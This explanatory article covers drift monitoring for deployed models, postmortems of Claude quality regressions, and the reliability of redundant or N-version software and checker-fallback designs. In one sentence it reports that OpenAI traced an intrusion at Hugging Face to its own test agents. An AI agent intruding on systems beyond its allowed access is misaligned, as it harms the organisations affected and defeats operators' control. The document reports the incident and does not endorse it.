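The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number per input, such as the probability that a classifier assigns to "cat". For any value z, the operator calculates the share of each batch that scores z or less. The test uses the largest gap between the two shares:

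D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose 20% of the old images and 45% of the new ones have a cat score of 0.5 or less, and the gap is no wider at any other score. D is then 0.25. Two batches from the same source also differ by chance, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate raises an alarm only when D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs in each batch. This threshold is 0.27 for batches of 50, 0.086 for 500 and 0.027 for 5,000, so a gap of 0.25 would set off an alarm with 500 images per batch but not with 50. A change that affects only a tenth of the inputs can move the shares by at most 10 percentage points, so batches of 50 will rarely reveal it.

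*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared several ways of applying such tests to images, each made up of thousands of numbers. The best method overall was to run the deployed classifier on both batches and compare the probabilities it gave to each of its ten classes. Ten tests at the 5% level would raise too many false alarms, so the paper divided the 5% equally among them, which is called the Bonferroni correction. Each test then has a false alarm rate of 0.5%, and the gap needed to raise an alarm with batches of 50 rises from 0.27 to 0.35.

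The researchers altered handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs in several ways, including adding noise, rotating the images and removing part of a class. The table shows how often this method detected the change.

| Change | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Any size, in 10% of images | 11% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
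| Any size, in all images | 26% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Even with 10,000 new images, the method missed nearly half of the small changes. An online service with a million requests a day receives 10,000 inputs in about 14 minutes, but a clinic that takes 20 X-rays a day needs 500 days to collect that many. Drift tests are therefore much more useful to large services than to small ones.

The tests also raised alarms about changes that did no harm. In one experiment, the old and new batches showed the same objects photographed from opposite ranges of angles. The test detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The test also flagged the standard division of the digits into training and test images. Researchers had treated this division as random, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

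To find out whether a change in the inputs is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues trained another classifier to tell old images from new ones. A person labels the images that this classifier most confidently calls new, and the operator tests the deployed model on them. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. But if only a few of the new inputs are unusual, the test will cover mainly those and may exaggerate how much worse the model has got overall.

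### Changes that do not matter to the model

A monitor can respond to changes that don't affect the model's answers. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two features. If one feature rises by 3 and the other falls by 3, the output stays the same. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, made changes of this kind inside two chest X-ray classifiers, each with 1,024 features, leaving the outputs unchanged. A monitor that tracked a summary of the features raised an alarm in all six trials, while one that tracked the outputs raised none.

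Badea and colleagues then altered the X-ray images in 30 ways, such as blurring and rotating them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. To measure harm, they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. If a model gives a disease a probability of 0.8 and the patient has it, that case contributes (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04. The size of the change in the features predicted the rise in the Brier score no better than guessing the average rise. A shift in the average output probability was the best predictor.

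This result favors watching outputs, but it depends on how harm is measured. When harm was measured as a loss in AUROC, a feature-based signal predicted it best. Both classifiers fell short of the minimum accuracy that Badea and colleagues had set in advance, so the experiment is better evidence of what the monitors respond to than of their value in a hospital.

### Raising an alarm only when errors increase

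In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that operators should test for an increase in errors and ignore changes in the data that don't cause one. Their method requires knowing the correct answers, but it still works if these arrive late or are available for only some cases.

An operator who repeatedly tests a model for a rise in errors is more likely to get a false alarm. If each monthly test has a 5% false alarm rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The operator could keep the total below 5% by making each test stricter, for example by allotting half of the 5% to the first test, a quarter to the next and so on. But the tenth test would then have a false alarm rate of only 0.005% and could detect little.

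Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a confidence sequence, a running estimate of the error rate with a margin that is valid at every moment at once. The program raises an alarm when

L_t > U + ε

Here L_t is the lowest plausible error rate in use after t graded cases, U is the highest plausible error rate on the original test data, and ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. If no harmful change occurs, the program's chance of ever raising an alarm is at most a limit the operator sets, such as 5%, no matter how often the operator checks the results.

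Suppose the model had a 10% error rate on 1,000 test cases. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, a test set of that size added a margin of about 2.5 points, which makes U 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off once there is strong evidence that the error rate exceeds 17.5%. A true rise from 10% to 16% exceeds the operator's tolerance but will probably never set off the alarm. A larger test set would reduce the margin, so the alarm could detect smaller rises.

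The method separated harmful from harmless changes in image tests. In one test, a network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on altered ones. Of the alterations reported, only moving the digits within the frame, which a person would hardly notice, consistently pushed errors over the limit. In a similar test with foggy photographs, only the heaviest fog consistently did so.

The program is slow to detect a change that comes late. For data that may drift over time, it tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate for 10,000 graded cases and a 30% error rate afterward. The average passes 15% only after another 3,334 cases, and establishing that with confidence takes still more cases. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any test does, but the operator then has to accept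 occasional false alarms. If each test has a false alarm probability of 0.1%, the guarantee is only that false alarms will come at least 1,000 steps apart on average.

Small drops in performance take longer to detect than large ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives an expected detection delay that is longer when the increase in errors is smaller. The method in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) is likewise designed to limit false alarms and raise correct ones quickly. No such method can give a warning before its labels arrive, so if outcomes take a month, the earliest possible warning does too.

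### Disagreement as a warning sign

D'Amour and colleagues showed that many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. These models usually agree on familiar inputs. If they start to disagree on new inputs, at least one of them must be wrong, and an operator can measure the disagreement without knowing which models are wrong.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring). Training many complete networks would take a lot of computation, so D3M uses one network and varies only its last layer. This layer learns a probability distribution over its outputs, from which D3M can draw many alternative sets of predictions.

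Before release, the program takes a batch of familiar inputs that the network did not train on. It draws the alternative sets, counts how often each differs from the model's usual answers, and keeps the largest count. It repeats this with many batches to find the normal range. Suppose that with batches of 50, the largest count is 6 or fewer in 90% of the trials. The program then raises an alarm if the largest count for a batch of new inputs is above 6, say 11. The false alarm rate on familiar data is about 10%.

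Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M in three cases where models were known to get worse: heart disease records from different hospitals, new photographs collected in the same way as CIFAR-10, and tissue slides from different hospitals. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm with batches of 10 and 50. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method.

| Method | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | Photographs, 10 | Photographs, 50 | Tissue, 10 | Tissue, 50 |
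|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| Comparing the model's outputs | 13% | 46% | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |

The new photographs look much like the old ones, and the two methods that compare batches did no better on them than random alarms. The disagreement methods detected most of these declines with only 50 images. On the heart records, however, a classifier trained to tell old records from new ones was the best of the four methods with a sample of 50.

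D3M did not beat Detectron overall. Its advantage is that it can run without the training data, which privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping, and without training anything while the model is in use. But its results were unstable. On the heart records, the detection rate with batches of 50 had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs, and the average rate fell from 38% to 25% when the batch size rose from 10 to 20. A hospital that installed one copy could therefore get a monitor much better or worse than average.

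Nguyen and colleagues also used records from general internal medicine wards. When they applied a model trained on patients from before 2018 to later ones, its performance hardly fell. D3M rarely raised an alarm, while other methods did so more often. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included other ages, performance fell clearly. Every method detected this drop, so D3M's main benefit on these wards was fewer needless alarms.

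Without correct answers to check a model's outputs against, no method can detect every decline in its accuracy. Suppose a virus mutates so that the same symptoms and laboratory values now indicate a different disease. The inputs, the model's outputs and the disagreement between models could all stay the same even though the diagnoses were now wrong. D3M's theoretical guarantees therefore depend on assumptions about how the inputs and the correct answers change.

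### Hospitals when COVID-19 arrived

The pandemic was a large, real change on which researchers could test these ideas. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. A classifier checked each image for 14 conditions. Kore and colleagues tracked its AUROC and ran a two-sample test on the images and the classifier's outputs together.

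The AUROC stayed roughly stable through the first wave of COVID-19. The two-sample test detected the change after a delay, and it also detected the end of the wave. An operator who monitored only the AUROC would have had no sign that patients with a new disease were being X-rayed.

A drift alarm may be useful even when measured accuracy does not fall, although Podkopaev and Ramdas's argument suggests it might be unnecessary. The AUROC here measured performance on 14 existing findings, so it could not show whether the classifier was any use in recognizing a new disease. The correct answers came from a program that read radiologists' reports, and a change in patients or in how doctors write could affect that program as well. Kore and colleagues therefore recommend treating a drift alarm as a reason to test the model again, not as proof of harm.

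Operators also have reason to watch a model's inputs when its accuracy looks steady, because the cases they check may no longer match the population. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate for men and 20% for women, and 90% of a hospital's patients are men. The overall error rate is 11%. If the hospital checks 90 men and 10 women each month, it will keep measuring 11% even after 90% of its patients are women and the true rate has risen to 19%.

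Averages hid other changes too. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the average measures moved by less than 3%, while scores for individual conditions varied more. But a team that watches 14 scores has more noise and more chances of a false alarm.

Batch size mattered here, as it had in the earlier image experiments. With 500 images, the test came nowhere near detecting even a 50% increase in the share of men. With 4,000 images, it detected a 40% increase. The type of patient also made a large and unexplained difference. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only at 30%. The pandemic experiment used batches of only 500, which suggests that COVID-19 changed the X-rays far more than these shifts did. Kore and colleagues did not correct for repeated testing, so some alarms in a long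 series would be due to chance.

An even simpler check is to count the alerts a hospital's model produces, which takes almost no extra work and doesn't require knowing the correct diagnoses. In the 24 US hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied in 2021, weekly figures show that the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert on a given day had stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks. It rose to 11% one week after the week of the first COVID-19 case and 15% after two weeks, so an automatic limit of 12%, for example, would have given a warning by then. The University of Michigan paused its alerts only after more than three weeks. The figures are pooled, so the right limit for a single hospital might have been different.

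The count doesn't measure how useful the alerts are. Wong and colleagues note that even accurate alerts might not have helped, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis, not COVID-19.

### FICO's fraud scores in 2020

FICO, a US credit-scoring company, faced a similar problem with software that thousands of financial institutions use to detect card fraud. Reuters' *When the AI goes haywire, bring on the humans* gives the company's account. The software scores each purchase from 1 to 999, with higher scores for likelier fraud. Fraud had historically been more common online than in shops, so when lockdowns moved spending online, scores rose, and the software advised banks to refuse millions of legitimate purchases.

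Automatic alarms alerted a team of 20 analysts who monitor the system to unusual buying activity. FICO's chief analytics officer, Scott Zoldi, said customers' habits were changing too fast for the company to rebuild the model. Instead, FICO advised US clients to raise the score above which they review and reject purchases from 850 to 900. Zoldi said that this spared clients from reviewing 67% of the legitimate purchases above the old limit, and that few customers had a purchase refused.

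The monitor only had to track the share of online purchases, which FICO already knew to be important. People then worked out why it had changed. The higher limit meant that fraud scoring between 850 and 900 would go through, but Zoldi said that clients still detected 25% more of total US fraud than expected in the first six months. All of these figures come from FICO, which sells the software and had good reason to present the episode as a success.

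Reuters also reports that Unity Software, whose tools choose which advertisements to show in video games, noticed too late that corrupted training data, among other causes, had made its model worse. The company expected to lose $110 million in sales in one year as a result. Executives acknowledged that they had put growth and new features ahead of monitoring.

### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs, 2025

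Language models are harder to monitor than fraud-scoring models because they produce text instead of a number, and few of their answers can be checked against a recorded correct answer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed accounts, called postmortems, of two periods in which quality fell.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers August and early September 2025. Before releasing a change to everyone, the company normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the model, and gives the new version to a small group of users. If users have trouble during this last step, called a canary release, the company can withdraw the change before it affects everyone else.

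The problem began on August 5, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent far more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Some were affected much more, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server.

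Meanwhile, a faulty setting introduced on August 25 to servers with Google's AI chips sometimes made the model assign a high probability to words that did not belong. Thai or Chinese characters could appear in the middle of an answer to an English question, and code could contain obvious errors.

In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software occasionally dropped the most probable next word, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, engineers rewrote that part of the program and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a third bug, a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable words, which the workaround had been hiding. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

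Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Suppose, for illustration, that users complain about 2% of normal answers and 20% of faulty ones. A normal service would draw about 200 complaints per 10,000 answers, give or take 14. If 0.8% of the answers are faulty, the expected number rises only to about 214, which is within the normal variation. If 16% are faulty, it rises to 488. Faults are also hard to detect in a canary release, because a small group produces few faulty answers.

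Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer can still pass. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three bugs produced different symptoms on different systems, which made the complaints look contradictory. When complaints surged on August 29, staff did not immediately connect the increase with the routine server change made that day.

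The company withdrew the faulty setting on September 2 and corrected the routing on September 4, but the correction did not reach every platform until September 18. It withdrew the rewritten program from one model after another and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which was slightly slower. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It promised to build better tools for investigating users' reports and to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service, where they could catch routing errors that do not exist in a test environment.

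### Anthropic's three product changes, 2026

Quality fell again the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints this time to three changes to the software around the models.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium because long pauses had made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown that medium reasoning gave slightly worse answers and much shorter waits, but the company underestimated how much users would mind the worse answers. Most users kept the default even after Anthropic added notices explaining how to change it. The company reversed the change on April 7.

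On March 26, the company released a change to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working but lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The repeated deletions probably also used up customers' usage allowances faster.

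This bug got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on April 10. Afterward, they tested the company's automated reviewer on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

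Anthropic made the last change on April 16, instructing the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had recorded no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

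A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a model passes 70% of 500 test tasks. If the company compares two versions in independent runs, the difference has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, so a true fall of 3 points is only about one standard error. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with a 5% false alarm rate, the company would need roughly 3,700 tasks. Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce this number. However, a change may affect only kinds of work the tests leave out.

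After this episode, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model separately for every change to the standing instructions. It would add a waiting period for changes that might make answers worse, and release them gradually. It is also improving its automated code reviewer, which will have access to more of the surrounding code.

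### User reports as a signal

Users' reports prompted Anthropic's 2025 investigation, and Anthropic credits them with allowing it to find and fix the problems in 2026. Users try many more situations than any test suite, and they can notice a fault that nobody thought to measure. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes how one user, Stella Laurenzo, examined 6,852 of her Claude Code session files, containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had become quicker to edit code and less likely to study it first. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but according to InfoQ the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic gives.

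Reports are slow, however. The 2025 routing error lasted 30 days before it was corrected, and the reduction in reasoning lasted 34 days before it was reversed. Reports also depend on a reader who can judge the answers. A commenter quoted by InfoQ points out that a programmer working with the agent can see a drop in quality and correct it, while an automated process may carry the error through three more tasks before anyone notices. A patient would be even less likely to recognize a mistaken risk score.

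An operator may also learn of a serious failure from the organization it harmed. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI traced it to its own test agents on July 20, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

These cases cannot show how often monitoring works, because companies are more likely to publish a postmortem when customers have already noticed a failure. Suppose a company's monitors catch 95 of 100 faults before users see them, and the company publishes accounts of two of the other five. The monitors will have failed in every published case. FICO's account may be misleading in the opposite direction, since a company that chooses to describe its monitoring will probably pick an occasion when it worked.

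## When does adding a second component make a system more reliable?

A monitor can show that a component has failed, but something else then has to do the component's work. Engineers can run identical copies of a component, run different versions that vote, or check the component's output and switch to a simpler fallback when the check fails. Each arrangement masks only some faults.

### Copies, versions and fallbacks

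When three computers run the same program on the same input, a voter can pass on any answer that at least two of them give. This works well against random hardware faults, because they usually occur independently in each computer. According to *Robust AI*, transient faults, such as a cosmic ray changing a stored bit, are about 1,000 times as common as permanent ones, in which a part needs replacing. Comparing copies can reveal such errors even when they produce no error message. Redundant processing uses two to three times as much energy as processing without redundancy.

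Running several copies of a program usually doesn't protect against a flaw in it, because every copy contains the flaw. The four generator control units on the Boeing 787 had this weakness. Similarly, three copies of an image classifier that receive the same foggy photograph will normally give the same wrong answer.

Software faults that appear only when the computer is in an unusual internal state are a partial exception. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the software without keeping them exactly in step. The copies were therefore seldom in the same state, and the pair survived 82% of the failures caused by software faults. In a separate experiment, researchers gave faulty programs a slightly altered input after each failure. The chance that the program failed again ranged from 0 to 99%,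 depending on the fault.

N-version programming, proposed in the late 1970s, is meant to deal with flaws in the program itself. Separate teams write N versions from one specification, and the system uses the majority answer. Writing N versions costs about N times as much as writing one, so the method has been used mostly in safety-critical software. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with multiple versions again now that language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

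Some systems use only two versions and stop when their answers differ. Knight and Leveson describe two examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control disconnects if its two programs disagree by more than a set amount, and backup procedures allow the aircraft to land safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. Comparing two versions can reveal an error but not which version is wrong, so this design suits systems that can stop safely.

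In the third arrangement, a checker examines the main component's output and switches to a fallback if the output looks wrong or dangerous. The fallback can be slower or less capable than the main component. The table shows which faults each arrangement can mask.

| Arrangement | Random hardware fault in one computer | Flaw in one program | Flaw that all the programs share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies that vote | Yes | Rarely, because every copy has the flaw | Rarely |
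| Different versions that vote | Yes, if they run on separate computers | Yes, if most other versions are right | No, if most versions fail on the same input |
| Checker and fallback | Yes, if the checker notices and the fallback runs on another computer | Yes, if the checker notices and the fallback works | No, if the fallback has the flaw too |

### How much a vote of three can gain

Suppose three versions each fail on a share p of inputs, and their failures are independent. The voted system fails if at least two versions fail. The chance that one particular pair fails while the third version works is p²(1 − p). There are three such pairs, and the chance that all three versions fail is p³, so:

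failure rate of the vote = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If each version fails on 1% of inputs, the voted system fails on 0.0298%, or about 34 times less often. Voting helps only if each version fails less than half the time. If each fails half the time, so does the vote, and if each fails 60% of the time, the vote fails 64.8% of the time. The voter can also fail, and if it does so on 1 input in 1,000, the whole system can't do better than that.

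Now suppose that 10% of each version's failures are common-cause failures, in which all three fail together. Each version still fails on 1% of inputs, made up of a shared 0.1% and a separate 0.9%. The rate for the voted system is approximately:

0.001 + 3 × 0.009² − 2 × 0.009³ ≈ 0.0012

The gain falls from 34-fold to 8-fold, and shared failures account for about four-fifths of the system's failures. Adding more versions helps little. If failures were independent, five versions voting would be about 1,000 times as reliable as one version. But because all versions fail on the same 0.1% of inputs, no number of them can reduce the failure rate more than 10-fold.

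### Some inputs are hard for every version

Programmers can produce versions that fail together even if they never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained this with a model in which inputs differ in difficulty. Let θ(x) be the share of all the versions that programmers might write that fail on input x. For a given input, two versions chosen at random both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that the system receives in use:

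chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The second can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time. But both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25, because one tail makes it more likely that the second condition applies. Similarly, a failure by one version suggests that the input was hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

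The effect is small for the coins because the two conditions differ little. It can be huge for software that handles most inputs perfectly and a few very badly. Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five inputs:

| Input | Share of use | Chance that a random version fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.45% | 70% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 30% |

A randomly chosen version fails on 0.58% of inputs in use. If versions failed independently, two would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but they both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. When one version fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing too. Even in a system that needs only one of the two to work, the second version prevents only about a third of the failures.

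Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions a designer would need, using made-up distributions of difficulty because they had no measurements. In one example, the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and the target is less than one failure in a billion. A designer who assumed that versions fail independently would use five, but would need 17 under Eckhardt and Lee's model. Adding versions can also make a system less reliable. If 60% of versions fail on some input, adding versions to the vote makes a wrong answer on that input more likely. In one example, the best number of versions was seven.

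An unforeseen condition may well be one of these hard inputs. If a specification omits a situation, every team that works from it may overlook that situation too. Voting would then be least useful in unforeseen conditions, although one team may still happen to handle them correctly.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986. Students wrote 27 programs from the same specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The instructors told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They used a different set of tests for each program so that a shared set would not filter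 out common faults.

They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. Most of the student programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

The statistical test started from the failure rate of each program. If the programs failed independently, the chance that two or more would fail on the same input was:

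1 − (chance that none fails) − (chance that exactly one fails)

Based on the programs' individual failure rates, if failures were independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, with a standard deviation of about 11. This happened on 1,255 inputs, which is 100.5 standard deviations above the expected number, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed together. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

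Separating the programmers by thousands of kilometers did not prevent their programs from failing on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be less than one, given how often the Irvine program failed overall.

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One of these faults arose where the programs had to recognize when three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two can lie in the same direction (an angle of 0 degrees) or in opposite directions (180 degrees). More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case, a mistake in geometry that the specification did not cause. It made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the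 second did.

### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), an advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate, and suggested that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their average program failed on only 0.07% of inputs. The figure was 27% in one UCLA experiment, though its inputs may have been deliberately difficult.

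The critics also cited a later UCLA experiment with six versions in six programming languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares the versions' answers, not their faults. In their own experiment, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of two programs caused failures on the same input. A test of independence would have to report how often the UCLA versions failed together, and Knight and Leveson found no such analysis in the published papers.

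*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, that team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, and had used a development method close to UCLA's. This is good evidence against the claim that Knight and Leveson's own result came from careless programming, though it does not address the objection that the programs were small and written by students, which applied to all the university experiments, including UCLA's.

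Knight and Leveson claimed only that failures were not independent for the problem they studied, so predictions that assume independence may be too optimistic. They did not claim that N-version programming is useless, but they advised against using it in crucial systems whose case for reliability rested on independence until more evidence was available. Such evidence is hard to obtain for the most critical software. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates such software requires.

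In Knight and Leveson's data, the average program failed on 0.0007 of inputs and the average vote of three programs on 0.00004, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have reduced failures more than 600-fold. According to Littlewood and colleagues, every controlled experiment they knew of had found systems with several versions more reliable on average. But an operator installs a particular system, and some votes of three in Knight and Leveson's data were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

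Experience with real systems is encouraging but harder to interpret. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure attributed to software design faults in a safety-critical system with diverse versions. But the makers of those systems had also taken great care in other ways, and the published data were too few to show whether spending the same money on testing one version would have improved reliability more.

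### Making the versions different on purpose

Separate teams may still use similar methods and find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions that developers build by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and:

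chance that both fail = (average θ_A) × (average θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance measures whether inputs that are difficult for one method tend to be difficult for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of a program's inputs depend on geometry and half on timing. Versions built by method A fail on 2% of the geometry inputs and 0.2% of the timing inputs, and versions built by method B have the reverse rates. Every version therefore fails on 1.1% of inputs. If failures were independent, any two versions would fail together on 121 inputs per million. Two versions built by method A fail together on 202 per million, while a pair with one version from each method fails together on only 40.

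A designer can't tell from the theory which methods will have opposite weaknesses. A different programming language, for example, would probably not have helped a student who had forgotten the 180-degree case. For a two-out-of-three vote, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix of methods without assuming conditions that nobody can verify in practice.

Airbus used deliberately different software versions in the A320's flight controls, but Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between the software and system engineers, who needed to talk to each other to catch errors in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor. A broader approach is to have subsystems measure different things. For example, an aircraft can have several instruments that estimate its speed by different physical principles,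 so that a condition that makes one instrument inaccurate may not affect another.

The same formula applies when one program (the checker) checks the work of another (the builder). In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes measuring how much their blind spots overlap by dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. If a checker misses 30% of the builder's flaws but only 10% of the independent ones, the ratio is 3. A team that tests its checker only on artificial flaws could therefore overestimate how well it will work on real ones. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 means the pair does better than independence predicts. Researchers have begun to measure similar overlaps between language models.

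### A checker with a simple fallback

A fallback that does less than the main component can be simple enough for engineers to prove it correct. Lui Sha based his 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, on this idea. It describes the Simplex architecture, which combines a complex, high-performance controller with a simple, highly reliable one. In 1998, Seto, Krogh and colleagues had presented the architecture as a way to change control software safely while the system is running, in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*.

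*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast program that they can't prove correct and a slow one that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. When it finishes, a checker goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is correct whatever is wrong with the fast program, so the engineers don't have to predict its faults.

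A checker often cannot determine whether a control command, such as an instruction to raise an aircraft's nose, is correct. In Simplex, it instead checks whether the simple controller could still stabilize the system after the command, and rejects the command if not. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. The aircraft's normal controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller is based on control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

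According to Sha, this guarantee requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the checker or the fallback. The fallback must also act in time and work despite every fault the designers included in their model. The check relies on assumptions about how the system moves and what its sensors report, so ice on a wing or a false speed reading could make a dangerous command look safe.

Outside cases where engineers can prove that both parts work, the benefit is the product of two probabilities. Let p be the main component's failure rate, d the chance that the checker detects a failure in time, and r the chance that the fallback then works. Leaving aside false alarms:

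system failure rate = p × (1 − d × r)

Suppose p is 1%, d is 90% and r is 95%. The arrangement masks 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of failures, which reduces the failure rate from 1% to 0.145%, about a sevenfold improvement. A perfect fallback would make the improvement tenfold. Any further gain would require a better checker, because this one misses a tenth of the failures.

False alarms reduce the gain because they replace a correct answer with the fallback's, which may be wrong. If the checker also raises an alarm on 5% of correct outputs and the fallback gets 5% of those cases wrong, this adds about 0.25 percentage points to the failure rate. The total failure rate is then 0.39%, so the improvement is only about 2.5-fold.

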